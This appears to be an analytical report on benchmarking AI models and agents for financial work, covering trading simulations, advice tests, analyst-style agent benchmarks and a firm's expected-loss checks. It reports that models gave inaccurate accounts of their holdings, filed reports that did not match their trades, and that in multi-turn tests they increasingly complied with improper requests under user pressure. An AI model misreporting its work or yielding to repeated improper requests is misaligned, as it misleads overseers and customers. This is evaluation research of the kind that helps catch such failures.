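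A firm would do better to set a separate minimum score for each task it plans to hand over to a model. For calculations, the minimum should be close to 100%, with the model given a calculator. For price prediction, no minimum makes sense until someone shows that any person or model can predict prices reliably.

### Predicting tomorrow's price

The price task covers 100 popular shares from 5 November to 24 December 2025. The model gets the previous month's prices, trading volumes, news and forum posts, and predicts a closing price. The prediction counts as correct if the true price is within 1% of it. In one item, Nvidia closed at $202.49 on 31 October and at $206.88 on the next trading day, so any prediction from about $204.83 to $208.97 would have been correct.

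The best model in the first published results, Qwen3-235B, got 36.9%, slightly more than the experts' 32.3%. Experts and leading models may have done no better than someone who always repeats the previous closing price. If a share's daily moves follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5%, which is plausible for a popular share, that person will be within 1% about 31% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2%, the figure is 38%.

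This baseline also makes the lowest scores look odd. Qwen2.5-72B scored 8.2% and InternLM2.5-7B scored zero, far less than copying would. The models probably failed to give their answers in the required format. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it asks for a range of 1% either way but gives an example with a range of 5%.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In the portfolio task, each of six models manages a simulated account of $10,000 in American shares. Once an hour during trading, each model can look up data and news, then buy, sell or do nothing. The final results cover 19 November 2025 to 30 March 2026. Because the models traded on news as it arrived, look-ahead bias is not a concern.

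The simulator charges for each trade. For a share whose daily returns have had a standard deviation of *v* over the past 20 days, and whose trading volume is *q* times its recent average, the cost as a fraction of the price is:

spread = 0.001 + 0.02v

slippage = 0.0005 + 0.01v + 0.005 / (q + 0.1)

cost = spread/2 + slippage

The spread is the gap between buying and selling prices, and slippage is the price movement while an order goes through. With *v* at 2% and normal volume, each trade costs about 0.6%, so buying and selling a share costs 1.2% before commission. A model that replaced its whole portfolio ten times would lose about 11% this way. In reality, an order of a few thousand dollars in a large American company would usually cost much less, so the simulated costs are rather harsh on frequent traders.

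DeepSeek-R1 gained 47.34%, while most of the other models lost money. However, its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, was 53%. An account that falls by 53% has to rise by 113% to recover, and many customers would have sold long before that. A simple momentum rule, which buys shares that have recently risen, gained 101.71% over the same period. On these results alone, a firm would choose that rule over any of the models.

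The results were different in the first version of the paper, which covered the period up to 24 December. DeepSeek-R1 was up 13.46% with a drawdown of only 8%, and four of the six models were ahead of SPY, a fund that tracks the main American share index. Guo and colleagues praised DeepSeek-R1 then for balancing risk and reward, but three months later its drawdown was more than six times as large.

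DeepSeek-R1's lead depended heavily on one decision, to buy shares in the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch. If the retailer had reported bad news that month, the model might have come last. A published screenshot from 30 December shows the model's account up $1,362 and this holding up $1,958, so its other trades had together lost about $600. The prompt limited each holding to less than 20% of the portfolio, but the model had put about $3,000 into this one, and the holding had grown to 44%.

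A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could produce a return like DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose six traders have no skill, so their expected return is zero, and each holds a few volatile shares with an annual standard deviation of 60%. Over these four months (0.36 years), the standard deviation is 60% × √0.36 = 36%. If their results are independent, the best of the six will gain about 46% on average, almost exactly what DeepSeek-R1 gained. The 60% is an assumption, but a drawdown of 53% in four months is consistent with swings of that size.

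Separating skill from luck takes much more time. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. After *T* years, a strategy with a true annual ratio of *S* will on average show a result about *S* × √*T* standard errors above zero. A very good trader with a ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years to reach two standard errors, the conventional threshold. Running each model many times would help to average out the randomness in its choices, but all the runs would still cover the same four months, so a strategy that happened to suit those months would look skilful in every run.

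### Checking the decision instead of the profit

Since profits reveal so little over a few months, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, audit how the model reached each trade. They gave 13 models simulated accounts of 1 million yuan to trade ten shares on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. Each model made three decisions a day from 2 March to 30 June 2026, for a total of 3,198 decisions. Eight checks then covered three areas:

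- Execution: whether the model filed a valid report, and whether the report, the order and the system's response match what happened in the account.
- Evidence: whether the stated reasons distort their sources, and whether they ignore important facts.
- Account and consistency: whether the model is right about its cash, holdings and profits, and whether its successive decisions on the same share fit together.

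The check for ignored facts is the most careful part. Annotators first listed the important facts about a share from material available at the time, without seeing what the model did or how the price later moved, and then read the model's report. A model could buy shares in a company with falling sales and still pass if its reasoning addressed the fall. It failed if it quoted rising revenue but ignored large losses reported in the same document.

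The models traded at 1,070 of the audited decision points, and 73% of these had at least one gap, meaning a confirmed fault or an issue that the records could not settle. The rate ranged from 52% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, excluding GPT-5.1, which never traded. Problems with evidence were by far the most common, at 67%, and nearly all of these were confirmed faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 made wrong or unverifiable statements about its account at 49% of its trading points, and Qwen3 235B's reports did not match its trades at 25%.

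Good returns did not mean sound decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.84%, compared with 1.66% for holding all ten shares, but 68% of its trading points had a gap. A compliance officer would find this useful because a firm must be able to explain a trade whether or not it made money.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the 73% with a rate for human traders, who also leave things out of their notes. Two of the paper's authors did the first round of annotation, though they agreed on about 96% of labels and outside reviewers helped settle the rest. Each model had only one run, on ten shares in one period.

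There is little evidence that the faulty trades were also the unprofitable ones. When the team replayed the accounts without the trades that had evidence gaps, returns rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points. But deleting the same number of purchases and sales at random raised returns by about 5.3 points, and 8.9 points was within the range that random deletion often produced. The checks are useful for supervision, but they have not yet been shown to raise returns.

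Newer models seem to make fewer of the simpler mistakes. The team later ran GPT-6 Sol on the same market data and found no execution or account gaps in its 96 trades, but found evidence gaps in 41. Its 4.85% return is weak evidence of trading skill, partly because its training data may include news from those months.

### Personal finance questions in Britain

Most bank customers never trade shares, but they do ask about pensions, debts and tax. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports a British test of 18 models on 121 such questions. On average, 57% of the answers contained mistakes. The testers asked each question five times and left one retired model out of the average (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on hard questions. Free models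 failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

Some of the mistakes could have cost users money. According to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension rule incorrectly, which could have cost a user £17,500 in tax. In another test, a model invented a rule that lets people stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad.

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so the 57% does not mean that more than half of the answers were false. If an answer needs eight such points and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it will pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which happens to match the average pass rate in this test. According to Randall, at least 55% of the failures were for incomplete answers, so at most about a quarter of all answers failed for any other reason. Invented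 rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance for 2.3% of failures. Leaving out a tax deadline can still do serious harm, but a customer's follow-up question is more likely to reveal a missing detail than an invented rule.

Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, whose advisers compete with free chatbots for clients' attention. Readers must give their name, email address and company to get the full report, which is a common way to find sales leads. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* quotes Saturn's chief executive calling for Britain's financial regulator to regulate AI, which could help firms that sell to regulated advisers. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but Saturn chose the questions and decided what a complete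 answer must contain. A bank should read the questions and marking lists before relying on the percentages.

A fair comparison would also need scores for human advisers answering the same questions under the same rule, but neither Saturn's public summary nor the press coverage gives any. Only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice, according to 金融界, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot is searching the web or asking a relative.

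Academic studies with less at stake commercially give a more mixed picture. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would move people closer to the saving and spending patterns that standard economic models recommend, although the advice was weak on rebalancing investments. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested were too cautious. They recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested. If the safer portfolio grew by 5% a year, the gap would be about 0.8 percentage points a year. An adviser's annual fee can easily be that large, and the study found that fees erased much of the human advisers' advantage.

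## Can models carry out whole pieces of financial work and keep to the rules?

Most questions that savers type into an app need one answer. An analyst's work is more often a chain, in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. Before a bank lends to a company, someone reads the accounts, removes one-off items from the profit, works out how much debt the company can carry, compares that with the bank's limits and writes a memo. Suppose a model gets each step of such a job right 95% of the time. If the job has ten steps and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is:

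0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To finish 95% of ten-step jobs without an error, the model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The 60% is only a starting point, because errors in real work aren't independent. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes ends up with 97.5% of steps right and completes 78% of the jobs. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, a page about a test of financial research, describes a model that recovered from a failed tool call. But a failed call usually produces an error message, while a wrong profit figure looks like any other number. Mistakes can also cluster in the harder jobs. If a model makes no mistakes on half of the jobs and gets 90% of the steps right on the other half, it still averages 95% per step but completes 67% of the jobs.

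Other effects work in the opposite direction, because in a chain the model has to find its own inputs and remember its earlier decisions. If that lowers the success rate per step to 92%, only 43% of the jobs come out right. Testers can't tell which effect is stronger by multiplying success rates, so they have to set whole jobs.

### Single steps and chains in CNFinBench

Ding and colleagues built CNFinBench partly to compare the two. The benchmark, published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, has 29 subtasks. Nine cover expertise, such as certification exams and loan decisions. Twelve cover autonomy, such as planning and calling software functions, and eight cover integrity, which means keeping to the rules. The 22 models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

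The median score was 44.5 on certification exams and 79.95 on loan analysis, in which the model reads a customer's details and gives one of two verdicts on a housing loan. Ding and colleagues conclude that models can do business tasks by matching surface features without knowing the rules behind them.

The two scores are hard to compare, though. Random guessing would average 50% on a task with two possible answers, whereas a model gets an exam mark only if it picks the right option however the options are ordered. The loan score also depends on the mix of loans. Three very different models, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 and Fin-R1, all scored exactly 80.7%, or 121 of the 150 loans. They may have approved nearly everyone in a sample where 121 borrowers were sound. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.5 on the exams but only 32.2% on the loans, which is worse than guessing. It would get such a result by turning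 down many sound borrowers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a lender would lose money through bad loans or lost customers.

The results table also contains a mistake. Each of the 22 models has the same score for basic financial knowledge as for report parsing, but the medians given in the text are 38.5 for basic knowledge and 81.05 for parsing. The scores in the table have a median of 81.05, so they are probably the parsing scores, and the table can't be used to compare individual models on basic knowledge.

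Ding and colleagues report that scores on the autonomy tasks drop 15.4 points from single steps to chains of steps. The chains are not the same steps joined together, so some of the drop may come from harder questions or stricter marking. The gap is larger between the two most similar tasks, with a median score, calculated from the table, of 82.5 for writing one function call and 53.9 for writing a workflow of several. In the workflows, models were better at choosing the right function than at filling in its details, and they mixed up units and got numbers wrong. When several agents had to cooperate, models assigned the roles well but often failed to work out which agent needed whose results.

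Most of these tasks require only a written answer. They are closer to planning on paper than to operating a bank's systems, where a wrong unit might stop the job or send the wrong amount of money.

### Improper requests over several turns

Some of the integrity tasks test whether a model knows the rules. On written compliance questions, the judges gave models higher marks for correct terminology (3.24) than for agreement with policy (2.86). An answer about money laundering can therefore use the right terms but leave out what the law requires a bank to do.

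Other tests check whether a model keeps to the rules when a user asks it to break them. Ding and colleagues built 321 conversations in which a simulated user sends four messages and pursues the same improper aim throughout. The user wants help with a crime, unauthorized access to data or procedures, or support for unsound investment views. Each conversation starts with 100 points and loses points for every violation, more for serious ones.

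Across the three kinds of conversation, average violations rose by 159% from the first round to the second. The largest rise, 280%, was for requests without authority. Their average went from 0.25 violations in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth. Models also scored lowest on these conversations, averaging about 45 points, compared with 61 for help with crime and 76 for investment views.

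The percentage increases look large partly because the first-round numbers are so low. The opening message is usually a neutral business question, which gives the model little to refuse. The rise therefore partly reflects the model's first encounter with an improper request, though its resistance may also weaken under repetition. A tester could separate these effects by sending the second message without the first. The later increase, from 0.95 to 1.40, is better evidence that repetition matters, although the later requests may also be more demanding.

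Single-message tests can miss this weakness. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 99.9 on two sets of single-message safety tests, but 44.6 on the longer conversations about unauthorised access. The scoring rules differ, so the size of the gap means little, but a bank that had run only the single-message tests would have had no warning of the problem.

A high safety score can also come from incompetence. ICE-INTERN-full-7B, a small finance-tuned model, scored at or near zero on certification exams, loans and most of the autonomy tasks. Yet it got 90.8 on one of the safety tests and beat GPT-5 by more than ten points on the conversations about unauthorised access. A model that produces nothing usable can't leak customer data. A test of rule-keeping should therefore also include permitted requests and count how many the model carries out.

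### FinGAIA: Chinese tasks with files and tools

*FinGAIA* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 407 tasks from seven parts of Chinese finance, including banking, insurance, funds and trusts. Some of the team also worked on FinEval. Four finance professors designed the tasks, trained students annotated them, and four people with over ten years in the industry had to approve each one. The process took about 90 minutes per task.

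The tasks have three levels of difficulty. The easiest, such as checking a customer's data, take up to five steps and one or two tools. Middle-level tasks, such as assessing a loan or looking for fraud, take five to seven steps. The hardest, such as allocating a portfolio, take around ten steps. Depending on the task, the agent has to search the web, read spreadsheets and PDF files, interpret images or run code.

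The testers entered most tasks by hand into the agents' own websites and checked the answers mainly by hand. The best of the ten agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT with Deep Research, got 48.9% correct, while human experts got 84.7%. These agents are well over a year old, so the 36-point gap is a historical result rather than a measure of current agents.

Averaged over the types of task, ChatGPT scored about 51% on the easiest level and 47% on the hardest. If each step had succeeded or failed independently, doubling the number of steps from five to ten would have cut 51% to about 26%. Either ChatGPT corrected many of its errors, or the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard a task is.

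Zeng and colleagues also compared agents with people on 50 of the tasks. The "experts" were doctoral students in finance, who scored 82.2%. ChatGPT scored 49.6% and undergraduates with no financial background scored 46.9%. With so few tasks, the gap between ChatGPT and the undergraduates could easily be due to chance. The paper's table shows ChatGPT scoring lower than the undergraduates on the hardest of the three levels (28.2% against 35.2%), although the researchers write that the best agents beat the undergraduates at all three.

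Researchers sorted a sample of the agents' wrong answers into five types. The agents failed to connect information in different formats, misinterpreted financial terms, lacked knowledge of a business procedure, made up reasoning, or mixed up the companies or causes involved. A better search tool would help little with the procedural errors, because an agent won't search for information about collateral checks unless it has already identified that a loan needs one.

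### Research in company filings

The testing company Vals AI focuses on a narrower job, research in American company filings. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the original test of 537 questions, which people with experience at large banks and funds helped to write. An easy question is what the software company Salesforce's revenue was in one quarter. A hard one is how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA).

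The agent can search Google and EDGAR, the American regulator's database of filings. It can also save a web page and retrieve parts of it later. A language model then checks the agent's answer against each key point in the expert's answer and looks for contradictions. The agent gets the mark only if its answer passes every check.

OpenAI's o3 led in 2025 with 46.8%. It took about three minutes and $3.79 per question, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for an expert. The agents used their tools very differently. GPT-4o mini made about 25 tool calls per question and often repeated a failing call without changing anything. Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two and tried to read documents that didn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best performers, kept checking other sources even after a successful search. The independence assumption doesn't hold for an agent that does this, because a later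 step can expose an earlier mistake.

A later version has 927 questions. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* reports that no model scored above 58% with partial credit, and none reached 46% when every part of the answer had to be right. On the two hardest categories, financial modelling and precedents, the best score was 23%.

Scores have risen since. Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* leaderboard for version 2.1 of the benchmark on 19 November 2026 with 69.47%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. If this version has about as many questions as the last one, the standard error is at least 1.5 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. They differ more clearly in cost and speed. Fable 5.2 took three and a half minutes and cost $4.83 per question, while Opus 5.5 took 33 minutes and cost $8.91. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines,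 scored 67.54% at 18 cents per question.

### Open-ended research for investors

Two benchmarks are called *FrontierFinance*. One is by Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), who work at Samaya AI, a company that sells research agents to investors. It has 220 requests covering an investor's work from finding ideas to following events. Some need one fact, such as the number of people US Steel employs. In one of the hardest, the agent has to find large biotechnology companies with late-stage trial results due in 2025, rank them by how much analysts disagree about their share prices, and analyse the top-ranked company's volatility and ownership.

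Former analysts and bankers wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, about 52 per request. Three language models from different companies vote on whether each criterion is met. In the main comparison, the agents had six tools: a filings search, share prices, web search, a web page reader, a search within long pages and a calculator.

Samaya's own system led with 56.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 49.2%. Samaya has a conflict of interest, and it also kept about 4,300 requests from the same collection process for internal development, so its system may have been developed with far more examples of this type of task than its competitors.

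The evidence is mixed for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the software around a model matters more than the model. Replacing plain web search with the six tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 20.7% to 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 33.0% to 45.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.5%, so a bank can't assume that a better set of tools will help every model.

The weakest areas were screening for companies, where the best system met 33% of the criteria, and research on whole industries and economies, where the best met 39%. In these tasks, the agent has to decide which documents to open and when it has found enough. One typical failure came from models using web addresses they remembered from training. About 27% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on websites that had not appeared in its earlier searches. These recalled addresses failed more often,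 because the page didn't exist or blocked automated readers.

Some low scores may be due more to the criteria than to the agents. Two analysts can screen the same market and produce different but equally sensible lists, so an agent that agrees with whoever wrote the criteria will score higher. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the differences average out over many requests. That argument is reasonable for ranking systems, but we still can't tell how close a score of 33% is to good work.

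### Work that takes a person days

The other benchmark named *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes from Kensho and its parent company, S&P Global. It has agents build financial models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a company's accounts or estimate its value. In one of the 25 tasks, a private equity firm wants to buy the games company Electronic Arts, and the agent must produce a workbook and a presentation. The agents can use a command line and control a computer screen, and they must find the filings themselves.

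Experts marked ten of the tasks using detailed criteria, deducting more for mistakes that would take a person longer to fix. They also judged whether someone could reasonably revise each output or would do better to start again.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, % | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Outputs needing a fresh start, out of ten | 1 | 2 | 6 |

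GPT-5.4 outscored the expert on three tasks and finished in about a twentieth of the time. Both agents were good at collecting information and explaining a business, but weaker at building a workbook that someone else could check and reuse. When Krumdick and colleagues had a language model mark the same outputs, it consistently gave the agents higher scores than the experts did. Automated marking would therefore have made the agents look closer to the human standard.

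*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) has still longer tasks, with 21 assignments from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. In the sample task, a seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two products go into production. An investment committee meets that afternoon. The agent receives 18 files, including accounts, emails, a chat log and the rules for share options, and must determine the company's true earnings, value the company against similar ones, calculate what each shareholder would receive and recommend a price. The reference answer is $50.803 million in cash, no later payment, and completion on 1 April 2026.

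Each agent works in the software people normally use with it and has web search and nearly all its usual tools. The graders examine the finished work and the record of how the agent produced it. They apply an average of 84 criteria per task, which cover the results, the use of evidence and the soundness of decisions.

GPT-6 Astra ranked first among 22 configurations in November 2026, meeting 57.6% of the criteria. The test has only 21 tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 49.5% to 66.2%, and the top four systems are statistically indistinguishable. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs $1.17 per task, compared with $6.73 for GPT-6 Astra.

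The typical failure was a correct calculation with the wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents used the wrong measure of earnings to calculate how much a company could borrow. In another, they applied every rule of a royalty agreement to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel. Agents also found important facts but didn't use them. In one acquisition, a different closing date would have saved the buyer $1.25 million. In several attempts, agents noted that the buyer could choose the date, but no leading model found the saving.

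Success at short research tasks is a poor guide to success at these jobs.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1, % | DeepFinance, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7 | 41.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8 | 54.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 61.7 | 21.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4 | 57.6 |

Inkling 2 Small nearly matched the leader on Finance Agent but met fewer than a third of DeepFinance's criteria. Across 14 models that are on both lists and scored above 56% on Finance Agent, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.2. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because leaving out weaker models lowers it and the software around the models differs. Even so, a firm that wants help with acquisitions shouldn't choose a model by its score on looking things up in filings.

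### Why 57.6% of the criteria is not 57.6% of the jobs

A system could score 57.6% by doing about 12 of the 21 jobs perfectly and failing the others completely, or by meeting 57.6% of the criteria in every job and finishing none of them. An average over criteria can't distinguish these two cases, although the first system would be far more useful.

The criteria also differ in importance. An agent could meet 83 of 84 criteria, a score of 99%, but recommend the wrong price, so the committee couldn't use its advice. Another agent might score lower because it missed ten criteria about sources and layout, which an assistant could fix in an hour.

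Missed criteria aren't always separate mistakes either. Suppose two agents each fail 36 of the 84 criteria in a job and score 57%. One chose the wrong earnings figure at the start, and all 36 failures follow from it. A reviewer who spots the figure can change one cell and recalculate. The other agent made 36 unrelated errors, so a reviewer would have to redo the work. For this reason, Hahn and colleagues warn against treating the number of failed checks as the number of reasoning failures.

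Kensho's results show that an average score is a poor measure of how usable the work is. GPT-5.4 scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus produced three times as many workbooks that had to be redone from scratch. The human experts scored only 77.2%, although nine of their ten workbooks were good enough to revise, so a score well below 100% can still reflect acceptable professional work. DeepFinance reports the hours a professional needs but no human score, so readers can't tell how far 57.6% is from what a good analyst would score.

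To estimate the share of jobs a model completes, a tester would have to define an acceptable result before marking. For the sale described above, the price might have to be within 1% of a defensible figure, with the earnings reconciled and every shareholder's payment correct. The tester could then report the share of attempts that met all the conditions and the time a reviewer spent on the others.

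### When professionals disagree

Competent analysts differ, which makes it difficult to decide what counts as a defensible figure. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much they differ. They found 65 companies for which two or three professionals had independently built valuation workbooks, then marked each workbook using another analyst's as the answer key.

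Across 108 comparisons, the median score was 0.33, so a typical professional would have failed two-thirds of the checks. About 93% of the comparisons scored below 0.70, and a third still did when the tolerances were four times as wide. Some of the workbooks used accounts from different years, but the median was also 0.33 when only workbooks from the same year were compared.

| Quantity | Agreement at normal tolerance, % | At triple tolerance, % |
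|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66 | 90 |
| Next year's revenue | 47 | 60 |
| Long-term growth | 27 | 47 |
| Share price | 24 | 53 |
| Discount rate | 13 | 56 |

Analysts agreed most on the risk-free rate, which they can largely read off the market, and least on the discount rate, the yearly return that they think investors should require from the company. Small differences in the discount rate have large effects. If a company will produce €100 million of cash next year and that amount grows at a rate *g* forever, its value at a discount rate *r* is:

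value = 100 / (r − g)

With *r* at 8% and *g* at 3%, the company is worth €2 billion. The typical gap between two analysts' discount rates was 1.47 percentage points. Raising *r* by that much, to 9.47%, cuts the value by 23%, to about €1.55 billion. That gap alone could account for most of the typical 25% difference between their share prices.

A benchmark that uses one analyst's valuation as the answer key would therefore mark many sound answers wrong. Lu and colleagues propose a different method, GAUGE. A program checks items that have a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. A language model judges qualities such as whether the revenue forecast follows the real drivers of the business. For a few numbers that analysts disagree on most, including the discount rate, the method accepts any value within a range taken from 1,001 professional workbooks.

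Suppose the reference analyst used a discount rate of 9%. GAUGE allows 3.74 percentage points either way, or 5.26% to 12.74%, then keeps only the part that overlaps with the usual range for the industry, say 7.5% to 11%. An agent that chooses 10.5% gets full marks. One that chooses 12% gets partial marks, because it is outside this narrower range by less than half the range's width, and one that chooses 14% gets none.

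GAUGE caps the total score when a model makes certain errors. One workbook passed 96% of the individual checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. Simple averaging would have given it 60 out of 100, the level of a professional pass, but GAUGE capped it at 40. The cap sensibly keeps many small successes from hiding a fault that makes the work unusable, and DeepFinance's percentage would be more informative with similar limits.

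To check the method, the team had 55 people do the same tasks. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 agents in July 2026, scored 53.4, below every senior analyst and most of the juniors. It had at most 30 minutes per task, while the senior analysts took a median of 200 minutes. Fable 5 passed 93% of the mechanical checks, about the same share as the senior analysts, but only 78% of the checks that need judgement, where the senior analysts passed 89%. Part of that gap may come from the method, since the accepted ranges reflect the habits of professionals like the senior analysts.

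The ranges are also an imperfect test. When the researchers moved professionals' figures by twice the typical disagreement, about a third still fell within the industry ranges. An agent can also score well by learning the industry average and applying it to every company. The agents showed signs of this kind of shortcut, as two-fifths of their discount rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. Because the ranges reflect what analysts usually do, they can also be skewed if the whole profession is too optimistic about an industry.

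A grader can reasonably accept a range of answers for a forecast, but not for a legal deadline or a customer's account balance. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research, makes a similar distinction between opinions and facts. It has 230 real requests, 189 of them in Chinese, and no reference answers. A language model writes criteria for each request, such as whether the answer explains its reasoning. An audit then extracts the factual claims from each answer and checks them against the agent's own records and outside sources. An answer loses 25 points and can score at most 60 if a false claim reverses its main conclusion.

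The agent that ranked first on the criteria alone lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth place. Its answers had looked complete, but some of their facts were wrong. Scores also fell as requests became more complex, from 89.44 for direct retrieval to 79.18 for the hardest requests. These scores are much higher than DeepFinance's, but they don't show that the agents did better work. The criteria come only from the request, so they can't include a saving hidden in the eighteenth file.

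NashNova also counted claims that were true but had no support in the agent's records. The choice of software around the model explained 28.6% of the variation in how often such claims appeared, and the choice of model explained 8.8%. A firm that must show an auditor where every number came from may therefore gain more by changing the software than by changing the model.

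## What must be checked before a model is put to work in a financial firm?

A bank loses almost nothing if a model gives a customer the wrong opening hours, but it may have to pay compensation if the model gives the wrong tax advice. Both mistakes count as one error when accuracy is measured, so a firm that sets a pass mark of 95% still hasn't decided how much damage it will accept. It would do better to estimate the expected loss, which is the average cost of the model's mistakes over a given period.

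To do this, the firm divides its questions into types, multiplies four numbers for each type and adds up the results:

expected loss = sum over question types of (n × e × u × c)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *e* is the share the model gets wrong, *u* is the share of those errors that nobody catches, and *c* is the average cost of an uncaught error.

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 customer questions a month. Of these, 9,500 are routine, and an uncaught error costs 5 yuan, mostly for a second phone call. The other 500 are about tax, and an uncaught error costs 2,000 yuan. Staff catch half of all errors.

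| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 3% of 9,500 = 285 | 5% of 9,500 = 475 |
| Tax errors | 30% of 500 = 150 | 10% of 500 = 50 |
| Accuracy | 95.65% | 94.75% |
| Loss from routine errors, yuan | 712.50 | 1,187.50 |
| Loss from tax errors, yuan | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Total loss, yuan | 150,712.50 | 51,187.50 |

With a pass mark of 95%, the firm would accept model A and reject model B, although A's mistakes cost about three times as much. Model A would be cheaper only if a tax error cost less than 9.50 yuan, because its better routine answers save 475 yuan a month but it lets through 50 more tax errors than model B.

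The firm can also use these numbers to decide which questions to give to a model. A tax question costs 300 yuan in expected losses with model A and 100 yuan with model B. If a human adviser can answer it for less than 100 yuan, including the cost of the adviser's own mistakes, the firm should not give tax questions to either model.

Better checking can also matter as much as a better model. If a second reviewer raised the share of tax errors caught from 50% to 90%, model A's total loss would fall to about 30,700 yuan, well below what model B loses without that reviewer. Model B would still be the better choice, since its loss with the same reviewer would be about 11,200 yuan.

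Expected loss is an incomplete measure because it doesn't distinguish 50 unrelated errors from one error repeated to 50 customers. The repeated error is more likely to cause a scandal, and models do repeat errors. A firm also can't offset help with money laundering against savings on phone calls, so it needs a separate limit for breaches of the law. That limit should apply to long conversations too, because models in CNFinBench broke more rules when users kept pressing them.

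### What a public benchmark leaves out

A public benchmark gives at best a rough estimate of *e*, for questions that somebody else chose. It contains no information about the other three numbers. The firm has to fill the gaps with its own checks:

| Missing from the benchmark | Check inside the firm |
|---|---|
| The firm's own documents and customers | Tests on its own past cases |
| The search tools, prompts and filters around the model | The same tests on the complete system |
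| Staff who check the answers or trust them too much | Silent running, then a limited pilot |
| Changes in customers' questions and in the rules | Monitoring of live answers |
| New versions of the model | Retesting before each update |
| Privacy | Tracing where customer data goes, and trying to extract it |
| Responsibility for errors | A named owner and complete records |

Tests on past cases should come first because they are cheap and can't hurt anyone. The firm should sample each type of question separately, since a random 200 of the assistant's questions would include only about ten on tax. If model B gets 20 of 200 tax questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which puts its monthly tax loss between 29,000 and 71,000 yuan. That range is wide but narrow enough to choose B over A.

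The firm should run these tests on the complete system. A model that gives the current tax rule when tested alone may still answer incorrectly if the search tool retrieves last year's circular. Replacing the model wouldn't fix this, so the testers should record which part of the system caused each failure.

### Silent running and pilots

Past cases are tidier than live ones, because someone has usually added the missing documents and worked out what the customer wanted. Silent running tests the system on live cases. It receives the same questions as the staff, but neither staff nor customers see its answers. Experts later mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the system. This gives the firm an error rate on current questions and a human baseline from its own employees. For the firm, they are a better comparison than FinEval's doctoral students.

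Silent running requires many cases when serious errors are rare. If a system handles *n* independent cases without a serious error, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean cases, the firm can claim only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 clean cases.

Silent running mostly tests the system on the first message, because customers can't reply to an answer they never see. In the Oxford medical trial, much of the trouble arose in the conversation between user and model. To observe such problems, the firm needs a limited pilot with real users, for example in one branch or for one product, with small sums of money and an easy way to reach a person. The firm should decide before the pilot starts which results would end it.

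A pilot is also the best chance to measure *u*, the share of errors that staff miss. The firm can plant known wrong answers among those that staff review, and intercept any that reviewers approve so that they don't reach customers. If reviewers stop 50 out of 100 planted errors, *u* is about 0.5, give or take about ten percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because some errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, are easier to spot than others, such as a plausible rule that expired last year.

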